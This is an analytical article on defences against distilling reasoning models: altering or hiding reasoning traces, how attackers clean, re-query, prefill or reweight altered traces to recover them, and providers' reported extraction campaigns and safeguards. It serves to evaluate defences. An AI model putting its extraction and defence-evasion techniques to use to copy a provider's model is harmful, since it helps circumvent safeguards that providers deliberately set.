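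The teacher's accuracy can't fall, because the sentences are deleted after it has answered. In tests that removed up to 10, 20 or 50 sentences per trace, Llama-3.2-3B and a small Gemma model lost more accuracy as more text was removed, though the additional losses got smaller. A third student didn't show this trend. But even with full traces, the students solved only 21%, 20% and 8% of the problems in MATH, the larger collection from which MATH500 comes, so the experiment is weak evidence about capable students. Li, Xi and colleagues improved their students by removing the R1 traces that changed direction most often. Because Hartman and colleagues' teacher was distilled from R1, a stronger student might lose little from TraceGuard, or even benefit.

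### Rewriting a trace in difficult language

Ma and colleagues had a large model rewrite each trace, and they searched automatically for the rewriting instruction that most reduced the accuracy of student models trained on the results. Another model's role was to propose instructions. The researchers used each instruction to rewrite 100 GSM8K traces, trained three small students on the rewritten traces and measured how far their accuracy fell. The proposing model then received these scores and generated new instructions, for five rounds. The most damaging instruction was to use an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon" that would make the reasoning less clear to non-specialists.

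The effect on students was far larger than PART's:

| Student | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, rewritten | GSM8K, answers only | MATH, original | MATH, rewritten | MATH, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 15.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 44.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 |

Training on the answers alone mostly gave even worse results than training on the rewritten traces. Javaheri and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B scored under 1% on GSM8K before training. Measured from that baseline, the rewritten traces gave the student about 14% of the gain from the original traces.

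The teacher's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.8% to 91.6% only because gpt-oss-120b did the rewriting and corrected some of the smaller teacher's mistakes. The company with the strongest model has no better model to correct it, so the fairer comparison uses gpt-oss-120b as both teacher and rewriter. In that case, the teacher's accuracy was almost unchanged (93.5% and 93.3%), while the student's fell from 54.5% to 19.9%, which is a weaker effect but still a strong one.

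It isn't clear that the difficult vocabulary causes the damage. When Ma and colleagues told the teacher to use such language from the start, students learned nearly as well as from ordinary traces. Perhaps the teacher followed the instruction less thoroughly, or perhaps rewriting a finished trace harms it in other ways, as Hwang and colleagues' results suggest. Testing a rewrite in clear language would have helped separate these explanations.

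This method makes traces worse for readers by design. An automatic judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the readability of the rewritten traces at 3.73 out of 5 and the originals at 3.96, but no people took part. The judge may also be unreliable. It rated the coherence of output from DOGe, a defence that retrains the teacher's last layer, at 2.91 in this study and 4.48 in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026). The models and problems differed, but Ngo and Chattopadhyay suspect that in their study the judge overweighted fluent openings and underweighted the broken text that followed.

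### Changing the style from inside the model

Ngo and Chattopadhyay also use awkward styles, but without a second model to do the rewriting. They collected 200 plain answers from the teacher and 200 to the same questions in a chosen style. They then averaged the teacher's internal activations (the lists of numbers it computes as it works) over each set. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $\hat{v}$ that stands for the style. While the teacher writes, they add a little of it to the activation $x$ in selected layers:

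$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha \, \lVert x \rVert \, \hat{v}$$

The strength $\alpha$ was between 0.03 and 0.1. The four styles were writing terse notes, wandering off to an unrelated subject before returning to the problem, trying a wrong method first, and using heavy jargon. In the jargon version of a question about a couple with two small children, nappy changes became the "diurnal exchange of substrate".

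The system picks a style at random for each request, which makes the pattern harder to learn. Asking for plain language doesn't reliably remove the style either. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay told the teacher to ignore any request for jargon and use everyday words, it dropped a style that came from a written instruction but kept one that came from the activations.

Mixing all four styles lowered most students' accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500 by about 6% to 12%, and the teacher lost little accuracy. This effect is modest, though using only the digressions cut Qwen2.5-3B's GSM8K score by up to 32%. In a small test, the method added 18% to the total writing time, while antidistillation sampling more than tripled it. With antidistillation sampling, about 10% of responses fell into endless repetition and 19% had no final answer, compared with 0.5% and 1% with the styles.

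Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume that the provider can recognise suspicious users and alters only their traces, so ordinary customers should not see the altered text. It therefore has to look plausible to a copier but doesn't have to be pleasant to read.

### The rephrasing objection

If a person can follow an altered trace, a capable model can probably follow it and rewrite the solution in a form that suits a student model. In Xu and colleagues' terms, this defence reduces only the trace's usable information, which a stronger model can restore.

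Early tests don't settle this objection because they used paraphrasers that mainly change wording. Such programs can't be expected to detect that a paragraph about geology doesn't belong in a problem about babysitting. Ma and colleagues ran their rewritten traces through Parrot, a light paraphraser from 2021, and students then did even worse. Ngo and Chattopadhyay tried DIPPER, which is somewhat stronger and can also reorder sentences, but it didn't restore the students' scores either.

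Ngo and Chattopadhyay then told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, to rewrite the traces in a plain, consistent tone, keeping every fact and number and dropping anything irrelevant. They didn't mention the four styles, but the rewritten traces were good training material again. Digressions, dead ends and jargon had been among the most harmful styles, but after rewriting they became especially easy to learn from, perhaps because those traces were longer and more detailed. Ngo and Chattopadhyay acknowledge that a capable rewriter can "substantially undermine" their defence.

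The result probably extends to Ma and colleagues' method, whose winning instruction closely resembles the jargon style. PART looks vulnerable for a different reason. To undo it, an outsider would have to move each conclusion back behind its derivation, and PART's own editing model does the reverse with 1.5 billion parameters. Even cruder repairs might work. When Lee and colleagues deleted the line where each answer first appeared, their student recovered most of what it had lost. Antidistillation sampling at high strength is harder to undo because it turns the text into gibberish, which leaves little to rephrase but is also useless to readers.

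The experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, however, used short answers and easy problems. The teacher's plain answers averaged only about 250 tokens, and the rewriter could have solved many of the problems itself. An outsider with the same rewriter might have done as well by training on the rewriter's solutions instead of the teacher's. Long traces on hard problems would be a more demanding test, because the rewriter may introduce errors into steps that are too hard for it. Hwang and colleagues' results suggest that even a strong model can make a long trace worse by rewriting it.

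### Whether raising the cost is enough

Defenders reply that a defence can be worthwhile even if it can be broken. Ngo and Chattopadhyay call theirs a cheap deterrent that forces a copier either to clean every trace or to pay for nearly useless data. They argue that it is better than blocking an account, since a blocked user knows at once and can open another. Ding and colleagues add that collecting more data is a poor way round PART, because student models trained on many altered traces did worse than those trained on fewer originals.

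The extra cost seems small, though. Ngo and Chattopadhyay's teacher took roughly two hours on one graphics card to write the altered answers to 7,473 questions, and cleaning them should take about as long because the rewriter is about the same size. At that speed, cleaning 100,000 traces as long as R1's would take around 550 hours on one card, or a day on 23. Models process longer texts more slowly, so the true figure would be higher, but a company that can afford to train a competitive model could easily pay it. The company could also check for altered traces by training a small student on the first thousand before buying the rest, or it could clean everything as a precaution.

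A provider that alters traces for everyone must do extra work on every query, while a copier only has to clean the traces it trains on. Altering traces only for suspicious users avoids most of that work and leaves ordinary readers' traces unchanged, but the defence then depends on catching nearly all of a copier's queries. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay altered half of the training traces, student models did about as well as with no defence. The students did clearly worse only when at least three-quarters of the traces were altered.

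## How should a defence that limits or alters the visible reasoning be tested?

Most tests of altered traces assume an outsider who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. A real competitor can ask again, clean up the text or pick out the best examples. Libon and colleagues argue that a claim of protection therefore means little unless it comes with three facts about the attacker:

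- the query budget $Q$, the total number of requests the attacker can make
- the data budget $D$, the number of distinct problems the attacker can ask about
- the interface profile $P$, which covers what users can send, what the provider does to the output and what it returns

Security researchers usually give the attacker a single budget, as Zhao and colleagues do in their survey. The budgets for problems and queries should be separate, because good problems are hard to write or collect, while repeating one takes only another query. An attacker with 5,000 problems and 10,000 queries can ask about each problem twice and keep the better trace. With only 5,000 queries, the same attacker has to choose between asking about every problem once and asking about half of them twice. Libon and colleagues set no limit on work done on the attacker's own computers, since the provider can't limit it.

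According to ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker gets roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the student model really improves on tests of coding, cyber-offence or biology. But an attacker could collect 10,000 transcripts by asking 10,000 problems once each or 1,000 problems ten times each, and a defence might stop one approach but not the other.

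### Cheap repairs to altered traces

Libon and colleagues tried their approach on antidistillation sampling, which changes the teacher's choice of words so that students learn less. They copied Savani and colleagues' set-up, again with Llama-3.2-3B as the student, and used 5,231 GSM8K problems. They concentrated on five strengths at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems. In the original test, when the teacher's accuracy fell by 20%, the student's fell by about 40%, leaving it worse than before training.

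Altered traces often get stuck on a word or a line. One correct solution ends with the emoticon "xD" printed dozens of times. The simplest repair was a short program, written by Libon and colleagues, that collapses repeated characters, lines and phrases. It needs no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence, yet it lifted the student above its untrained score at all five strengths. The original test had therefore overstated the protection even against an attacker who asks each question once.

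Cleaning worked better still when GPT-4o mini also marked nonsense tokens for deletion. The student then lost only about as much accuracy as the teacher had. GPT-4o mini could only delete text, so it couldn't add its own knowledge to the traces. Neither putting words like "hmm" and "wait" back into the traces nor discarding traces with wrong answers helped much.

Libon and colleagues then let the attacker repeat a question up to twice whenever the teacher's answer was wrong. With $Q = D$ this made little difference, because each repeat used up a query that could have gone to a new question. With $Q = 2D$, the student almost fully recovered at the three lowest defence strengths. The attacker has to know which answers are wrong, but that is easy with a published collection of problems like GSM8K.

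The last repair depends on prefilling, which lets users write the opening words of a response. Anthropic has withdrawn this feature. Libon and colleagues made every response start with the word "First", and the student gained about five more percentage points at every query budget. With the larger budgets, the student almost fully recovered at all five strengths.

It may seem odd that one harmless word can do this. Antidistillation sampling changes a choice most easily when the teacher is undecided, and a teacher that has already written "First" is less undecided about what follows. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the teacher gave "pair" 70% and "add" 30%, and the defence favoured "add" by 5 units. "Add" becomes the likelier word once

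$$5\lambda > \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

or at any strength $\lambda$ above 0.17. If the teacher had given "pair" 95%, the defence would need a strength above 0.59.

DeepSeek still offers prefilling, so the same defence would be weaker behind its interface than behind Anthropic's. A provider that adds or removes a feature has to test its defence again.

### How many queries the attacker should get

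If more queries help the attacker, a tester could make almost any defence fail by allowing enough of them. Libon and colleagues suggest a limit based on what the defence costs honest users. A defence that makes the teacher less accurate forces those users to ask again too, and there is no reason to assume that an attacker would ask less often than they do. The matched-utility budget is

$$Q = D \times \text{average number of queries an honest user needs for a correct answer}$$

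Suppose the altered teacher is right 70% of the time on every problem. An honest user then needs $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ queries on average, so an attacker with 5,231 problems gets about 7,470 queries. Real problems vary in difficulty, which raises the number. If the teacher is right 95% of the time on half of the problems and 45% on the other half, its accuracy is still 70%, but the average rises to

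$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{0.95} + \frac{1}{0.45}\right) \approx 1.64$$

and the attacker gets about 8,570.

With this budget, the student's accuracy almost fully recovered at the higher of the five strengths. Libon and colleagues estimated this from their other measurements instead of training students at exactly these budgets. Their budgets are also too small, because they left out problems the teacher couldn't solve in 16 attempts. When they degraded the traces by raising the temperature instead, extra queries made almost no difference, so the recovery came from undoing the defence and not just from better data.

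The rule seems fair for defences that cause wrong answers, though it assumes that honest users notice the wrong answers and keep trying. It is less useful for defences such as PART and TraceGuard, which change the trace after the teacher has answered. Users still get as many correct answers as before, so the attacker gets no extra queries under the rule, even if the reasoning has become unreadable. Tests of these defences must measure the loss to readers some other way.

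### Students that choose what to learn from

An attacker can also improve the training without asking anything more. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, treat the defence as a game between a teacher and a student. The provider alters the teacher so that its traces are as useless for training as possible, but it can't change the teacher too much without driving away customers. The student then gives more weight to the most useful of the traces it receives. In symbols, the game is

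$$\min_{\tilde{p}} \; \max_{q} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim q}\big[v(x, y)\big]$$

subject to

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde{p} \,\|\, p_T) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \tilde{p}) \le \rho$$

where both divergences are averages over the questions. Here $p_T$ is the original teacher, $\tilde{p}$ is the altered one, and $q$ is the mixture of traces that the student effectively trains on. The value $v(x, y)$ measures how much the student gains from trace $y$ on question $x$. The number $\varepsilon$ limits how far the provider may move from its original model, and $\rho$ limits how selective the student may be. If $\rho = 0$, the student has to train on everything equally, which is what most tests assume.

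For a given altered teacher, the student's best choice is

$$q(y \mid x) \propto \tilde{p}(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, v(x, y)}$$

where $\eta$ rises with $\rho$. Suppose a student has three traces with values of 2, 0 and −2. A passive student gives each a third of the weight. With $\eta = 0.5$, the weights become 67%, 24% and 9%, so the student doesn't discard the worst trace but learns little from it.

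Allouah and colleagues estimate $v$ by calculating whether a small training step on the trace would also lower the student's error on a separate set of problems. They repeat the calculation throughout training because the student changes.

The same mathematics gives the provider's best choice, $\tilde{p} \propto p_T\, e^{-\lambda v}$, and antidistillation sampling turns out to be an approximation to it. Allouah and colleagues also derive a cheaper defence by assuming that a trace is most valuable where the teacher is much more confident than a small model $p_S$ that stands in for the student. The rule then becomes a blend of the two models:

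$$\tilde{p} \propto p_T^{\,1-\gamma}\, p_S^{\,\gamma}$$

With this method, called Product-of-Experts, a nonsense word that both models give a low probability stays unlikely, whereas antidistillation sampling can raise its probability if the word would harm the student enough.

They tested both defences with the same kinds of teacher and student that Libon and colleagues used. Scores are rounded percentages, averaged over three training runs.

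| Test and traces | Teacher | Passive student | Reweighting student | Time to write traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, unaltered | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| MATH, unaltered | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

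Against antidistillation sampling, the reweighting student scored roughly 50% higher than the passive one on both tests. On GSM8K, where the student scored 0.76% before training, reweighting raised its retained gain from about 59% to 90%. The defence that takes more compute also lost its advantage over the one that takes less. The MATH results for Product-of-Experts are uncertain because the passive student's scores varied a lot between runs.

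The reweighting student also has separate problems that it uses to judge traces, which could make the comparison unfair. But reweighting didn't help when the traces were unaltered, so the gain seems to come from avoiding spoiled traces rather than from a generally better way to train.

A much simpler selection rule didn't work nearly as well as reweighting. When Allouah and colleagues discarded every trace that contained the wrong script or repeated a token more than eight times in a row, the passive student gained only 2.6 points against antidistillation sampling and still scored 15.7 points below the reweighting student. Libon and colleagues gained much more by removing repetitions, perhaps because they cut only the repeated text and kept the rest of the trace. An attacker could easily clean the traces and then reweight them, so neither result shows the most that an attacker could recover.

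The effect of a defence also depends on details that a provider might change to save money. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter stand-in with one half the size but kept antidistillation sampling at the same strength, the teacher's accuracy fell to 21%. They had to halve the strength to restore it. Testers comparing two defences should therefore tune each one until the teachers are about equally accurate.

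### What is left for the reader

Teacher accuracy is a poor measure of how much a defence harms honest users, because the teacher can still get the right answer while its reasoning gets worse. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* calls this "anti-distillation hacking". For example, the teacher might switch language in the middle of an English solution.

Allouah and colleagues examined the training data that Ma and colleagues had published with their rewriting defence. The median rewritten trace had two words, compared with 240 in the original, and 72% had five words or fewer. If the student models were trained on these data, they did badly mainly because almost no reasoning was left. This would explain why they scored little better than students trained on answers alone. A provider could get much the same protection by hiding the trace.

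Allouah and colleagues also scored the traces themselves. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate, from 1 to 5, whether a reader could identify each step, see why it mattered and check it. Product-of-Experts got more high ratings than antidistillation sampling. Human ratings of 30 traces were close to the model's, differing by 0.4 points on average. But this is a small sample of judgements about text. A better test would give people traces with planted mistakes and count how many they find.

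### Why the untrained student's score matters

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared nine ways of changing a teacher's output under the same conditions. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the training set had 10,000 questions. Jiang reports two ratios for each defence. Distillation effectiveness is

$$\text{DE} = \frac{\text{student's score with the defence}}{\text{student's score without it}}$$

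and distillation cost, DC, is the share of its own score that the teacher loses. A good defence would have a low value for both. These are some of the underlying scores, in percent:

| Defence | Teacher, MATH500 | Student, MATH500 | Student, HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 67.8 | 91.5 |
| Light paraphrase | about 78 | 66.0 | 92.7 |
| Moderate paraphrase | 78.4 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 72.2 | 69.4 | 90.2 |
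| 30% of responses deliberately wrong | 60.0 | 66.6 | 93.9 |
| Reasoning removed | 12.6 | 31.4 | 93.9 |

Jiang concludes that paraphrasing the reasoning offers no real protection, and that removing it protects maths but not code. Code may be different because a program already contains its own method.

The maths results are weaker evidence than they seem, because Jiang gives no score for the student before training. Zhang and colleagues measured 71.2% for the same model on MATH500, though with different settings. That is higher than the 67.8% it scored in Jiang's test after training on unaltered responses, so the training may not have taught it any maths. If so, paraphrasing had nothing to prevent, and a DE close to 1 shows only that two students that had learned no maths scored about the same.

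Jiang describes the removal defence as taking the reasoning out of a finished response and returning the answer, which should leave the answer as correct as it was. But the teacher's score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, probably because the removal often lost or damaged the answer too. The student's low score could then be due to bad answers as much as to missing reasoning, and a provider that removed the reasoning without damaging the answers might see a smaller effect.

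Jiang also ran the teacher with its reasoning mode off, so the paraphrased texts were ordinary worked solutions. Hwang and colleagues rewrote long reasoning traces, and their students did much worse. Jiang's results therefore shouldn't reassure anyone who wants to copy hidden reasoning, or worry a provider that summarises it.

Jiang points out that a defence that fails against someone who trains on the raw responses will also fail against someone more skilful. A simple test is therefore enough to reject a defence, but not to approve one. The rejection is valid only if the student could have improved by training on the undefended outputs.

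An experiment by Allouah and colleagues shows how much the baseline can matter. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on the summaries that three commercial models provide, and separately on questions with only their answers:

| Training material | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and answers | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
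| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |

Training on any of the three models' summaries seems to improve the student's scores a lot over the untrained student's on both GSM8K and MATH. The gain over the student trained on answers is still large on GSM8K but only 1 to 5 points on MATH, so most of the improvement on MATH didn't need any of the reasoning.

### Pooling fragments from repeated queries

A provider that shows excerpts has to consider what happens when someone collects several of them. Suppose the provider stores one trace and shows a random fifth of its steps on each request. Any given step stays hidden on a request with probability 0.8, so after $n$ requests an outsider has seen an expected share of

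$$1 - 0.8^n$$

If each request has an independent 20% chance of revealing any given step of a trace, ten requests reveal on average $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%, of the steps. For a trace of 100 steps, 31 requests have about a 90% chance of revealing all of them.

The outsider may not know the order of the steps, though. If the provider marks the gaps, every step has a known position. If it closes the gaps without marking them, the outsider can be sure of the order of two neighbouring steps only when both appear in the same fragment. A given pair does so about 4% of the time, so ten requests settle the order of only about a third of the neighbouring pairs. A reader can often work out the rest from the meaning. For example, "there are 50 pairs" has to come after the idea of pairing.

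Mathematicians have studied the same problem with strings of 0s and 1s, where meaning is no help. They call it trace reconstruction, where a "trace" is a copy of the string with some digits deleted. *Beyond trace reconstruction* (Ban, Chen and colleagues, 2019) explains that recovering a single string is trivial if the gaps are marked. If the gaps are closed, the best general method it cites could need as many as $2^{O(n^{1/3})}$ copies of a string of length $n$, and nobody knew at the time whether far fewer would be enough. Reasoning steps are much easier to match up, because two steps are rarely identical.

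A provider can prevent this kind of pooling by choosing the visible steps once and showing the same ones every time. Usually it won't need to, because a model picks its words partly at random and writes a new trace for each query. Ten queries then show a fifth of each of ten traces, without making any one trace more complete. Pieces from different traces may not fit together either. For the sum from 1 to 100, one trace might count 50 pairs while another multiplies the average by 100, and these steps are both correct but belong to different solutions.

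Mixing strings can hide the originals. Suppose a source returns either 0000 or 1111, each half the time, and shows one position per query. An outsider will see 0 and 1 equally often at every position. A source that returns 0011 or 1100 with the same odds would look identical, however many queries the outsider made. Longer fragments help because they show which digits occur together. But Ban and colleagues proved that with closed gaps the number of copies needed is at least $n^{\Omega(\ell)}$, where $\ell$ is the number of different strings, so each extra string can multiply the number of copies needed. *Improved Algorithms for Population Recovery from the Deletion Channel* (2020) describes methods that recover a small number of strings from little more than the number of copies known to suffice for one. Both results assume that the same strings recur, whereas a model will hardly ever write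 the same long trace twice.

The outsider can still learn the solution this way. Suppose a key idea takes up one step in a share $s$ of the model's traces for a problem. The chance of seeing it at least once in ten queries is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2s)^{10}$$

The chance that the idea is revealed is 89% if every trace uses it, 65% if half do and 18% if one in ten does. The fragments will therefore quickly reveal an idea that the model relies on, even though no complete trace is shown.

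There seems to be no published experiment on whether a student would learn more from such a collection. Libon and colleagues asked the same question several times but kept only one complete trace. A direct test would compare three ways of spending the same number of queries: on fragments of one stored trace, on fragments of new traces for the same problem, and on one fragment each for many different problems. Another model could merge the fragments for each problem before training. If the students that saw many problems did best, pooling would waste queries, and the provider could worry about total volume instead.

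Repeated queries also matter when a defence alters the trace. Ngo and Chattopadhyay's defence picks a style separately for each query, even when the question is the same, so an attacker who asks three times may see three styles and can keep the plainest. A fair test of this defence would therefore let $Q$ exceed $D$.

### The comparisons a sound test needs

To find out whether hiding or altering a trace prevents copying, researchers need to train the same student on several kinds of material, using the same questions each time:

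| Training material | What the score tells a provider |
|---|---|
| None | What the student could already do |
| The teacher's answers only | What it gives away even if it hides all the reasoning |
| A surrogate's own traces | What an outsider could achieve without the teacher |
| Fragments or altered traces, as shown | What they teach someone who makes no effort |
| Reconstructed or cleaned traces | What they teach someone who makes an effort |
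| Full, unaltered traces | What it would give away by showing everything |

If full traces produce a clear gain over the untrained student, the provider should compare that gain with the largest gain from the fragments, raw or reconstructed, because an attacker will use whichever works better.

A test should compare training on the reconstructed traces with training on the surrogate's own traces, a baseline that is easy to forget. An attacker who rebuilds traces already has the surrogate's, and Zhang and colleagues note that adding them to the training set costs nothing. If the reconstructed traces do no better than the surrogate's, the provider's fragments haven't contributed anything, and hiding more of them won't help. For a fair comparison, researchers should keep only the surrogate traces that reach the right answer.

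Every student, including the one with no distillation, should then go through the same reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues point out that earlier academic tests stopped before this stage, as did Anthropic's test in its August 2026 risk report. Results from Javaheri and colleagues and from OpenAI show that the gap between students trained on fragments and those trained on full traces can shrink, grow or reverse after reinforcement learning. A student that gets no lasting benefit from full traces can't be used for this part of the test, and several of Javaheri and colleagues' Qwen students got none.

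This gives twelve scores for one teacher, one student and one set of budgets, and each should come from several training runs. The reinforcement learning makes this expensive for a university but not for a large provider, which also has the full traces of its own models. Nobody has yet published the full set. Zhang and colleagues had all six kinds of material with R1 as the teacher but did no reinforcement learning, while Javaheri and colleagues did reinforcement learning but didn't train a student on the answers alone.

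## What have providers' own protections achieved, and what do they cost users?

Providers publish little about how much a student model learns from what they show. Most of their figures cover how many outputs outsiders collected or how often attempts to extract the hidden reasoning succeed. These figures date from 2026, when American companies began to describe in detail the campaigns against their models.

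### The campaigns that providers reported

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that began in early July and specifically targeted the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models.

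| Accuser and date | Accused | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| OpenAI, September | People associated with Moonshot AI, for the core of the activity | 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July |

OpenAI's 16,000 requests are attempts, as 日本時事新聞 points out, and not all of them succeeded. But outsiders have recovered full hidden traces from commercial services.

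Much of the traffic that Anthropic described was not an attempt to obtain hidden reasoning traces. MiniMax concentrated on coding and using software tools. Some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria to produce rewards for reinforcement learning. Hiding the trace does not prevent this. Other DeepSeek prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, which gives a reconstructed trace rather than the hidden one.

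In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), which refers back to its September threat report, Anthropic also accuses Zhipu, another Chinese developer, of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading American models. US authorities issued advisory AA26-251A in September, and 日本時事新聞 reports that they accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. OpenAI had already told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a publication on national security law.

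Nearly all of this information comes from the accusers. Anthropic says it identified the three companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms, and that some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But Anthropic only describes this evidence, so outsiders can't check the attribution or the counts. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI also gave no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. As of June, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not published detailed replies to Anthropic's accusations.

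People also disagree about what counts as wrongdoing. Lichtenberg (2026) places the February accusations in a long dispute over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, and its complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of service. It also claims that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models. The number of exchanges can't establish that, because it doesn't measure how much the resulting models improved.

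### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Both companies have since changed how they handle the encrypted traces that customers send back on later turns. OpenAI now ties each trace to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, OpenAI's newer models discard all the reasoning after that point. According to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, on a Chinese financial news site, Anthropic has a similar feature for Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Users with accounts opened after 31 August 2026 can't edit the conversation history at all.

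Both also use classifiers to detect attempts to extract reasoning. OpenAI runs one on incoming requests and another on the output. The output classifier also checks the values that a model passes to outside tools, because reasoning could leak there without appearing in the answer. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning while still giving ordinary explanations. The training material includes attacks that worked in the past.

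Finally, both companies ban accounts. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI bans between several thousand and tens of thousands a week. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands, some less than two hours after they began an attack. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning get stricter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for the requests it blocks, so failed attempts cost the attacker money.

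### What the published figures count

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have reduced the data harvested by distillers by "around 90 to 99 percent". *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, gives the company's more exact wording, that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is now 10 to 100 times lower, which is the same reduction.

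The figure is an estimate of text taken in real use, and Anthropic can only count extraction it detects. According to 日本時事新聞, the figure also covers only Anthropic's own platform, but the networks Anthropic described in February also reached Claude through other companies' cloud services. If some copiers moved to those services, or found a method Anthropic hasn't noticed, the true fall is smaller.

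OpenAI's figures come from an internal test in which attacking models tried to extract hidden reasoning and adjusted their approach based on the responses. They had only the information an outside user would have. The table shows the average success rate across six attacking models.

| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
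| From earlier questions | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Both the model and the safeguards differ between the columns, so the test doesn't show how much of the fall is due to the new safeguards. OpenAI has begun to apply some of them to GPT-6 Astra as well, and testing that combination would separate their effect from the model's.

If each attempt succeeded independently, the average number of attempts needed to collect $n$ traces at success rate $p$ would be

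$$\frac{n}{p}$$

To get 10,000 traces from earlier questions, an attacker would have needed about 18,500 attempts when the success rate was 54.0%, and would need 5 million now that it is 0.2%. Current questions, at 0.9%, would take about 1.1 million attempts. Campaigns of that size have happened (Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax), but they are far easier to notice than the two-day burst in July.

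Real attempts aren't independent, though. An attacker who finds a method that works will reuse it until the provider blocks it. A low average success rate across many methods therefore offers less protection than the calculation suggests, and much depends on how quickly the provider finds the method that works. OpenAI advises other developers to record successful attacks and retry them whenever they update their defences.

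A large cut in extraction may also reduce what a student model learns by much less. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen on traces rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini's outputs, 5,000 examples gave it about 65% of the gain on JEEBench that it got from 15,000. A copier collecting a million traces would still have 100,000 after a 90% reduction and 10,000 after a 99% reduction. The latter figure is roughly the minimum that Anthropic's August risk report set for a successful attack.

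Neither company's figure shows how much a student could learn from the answers and summaries that remain visible, because both count only reasoning that was supposed to stay hidden. Anthropic has published one relevant result, in which a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. The gap is 43 of the test's 500 problems, which is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of problems.

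Like OpenAI's comparison of summaries and full traces, this result supports the case for hiding the exact text. But 许's article doesn't give the student's score before training, which heavily affects how much of the gain the summaries preserved. They gave the student 58% of the gain from full traces if it started at 60%, but only 17% if it started at 70%. In either case, the student trained on summaries could program well, and its training used nothing that Anthropic hides.

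### Detection across many requests and accounts

A single request from someone trying to copy a model often looks ordinary. Anthropic cites a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, and many honest customers might write something similar. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all directed at the same narrow skill.

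The activity of a single account can also look normal. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account (16 million across 24,000 accounts), which a busy developer could easily reach. OpenAI's July burst averaged about four requests per user, so no sensible limit on individual accounts would have stopped it.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attempt at extraction, and a classifier catches 99% of these attempts but also flags 0.1% of ordinary requests. Out of every 10,000 requests, it will flag about one real attempt and ten ordinary ones, so a provider that banned every flagged account would mostly ban honest customers. Now suppose the provider can link 4,000 accounts that have sent a total of 16,000 requests. If they all belonged to ordinary customers, the classifier should flag about 16 of those requests. If it flags 1,000, the accounts probably don't all belong to ordinary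 customers, even though each has sent only four requests on average.

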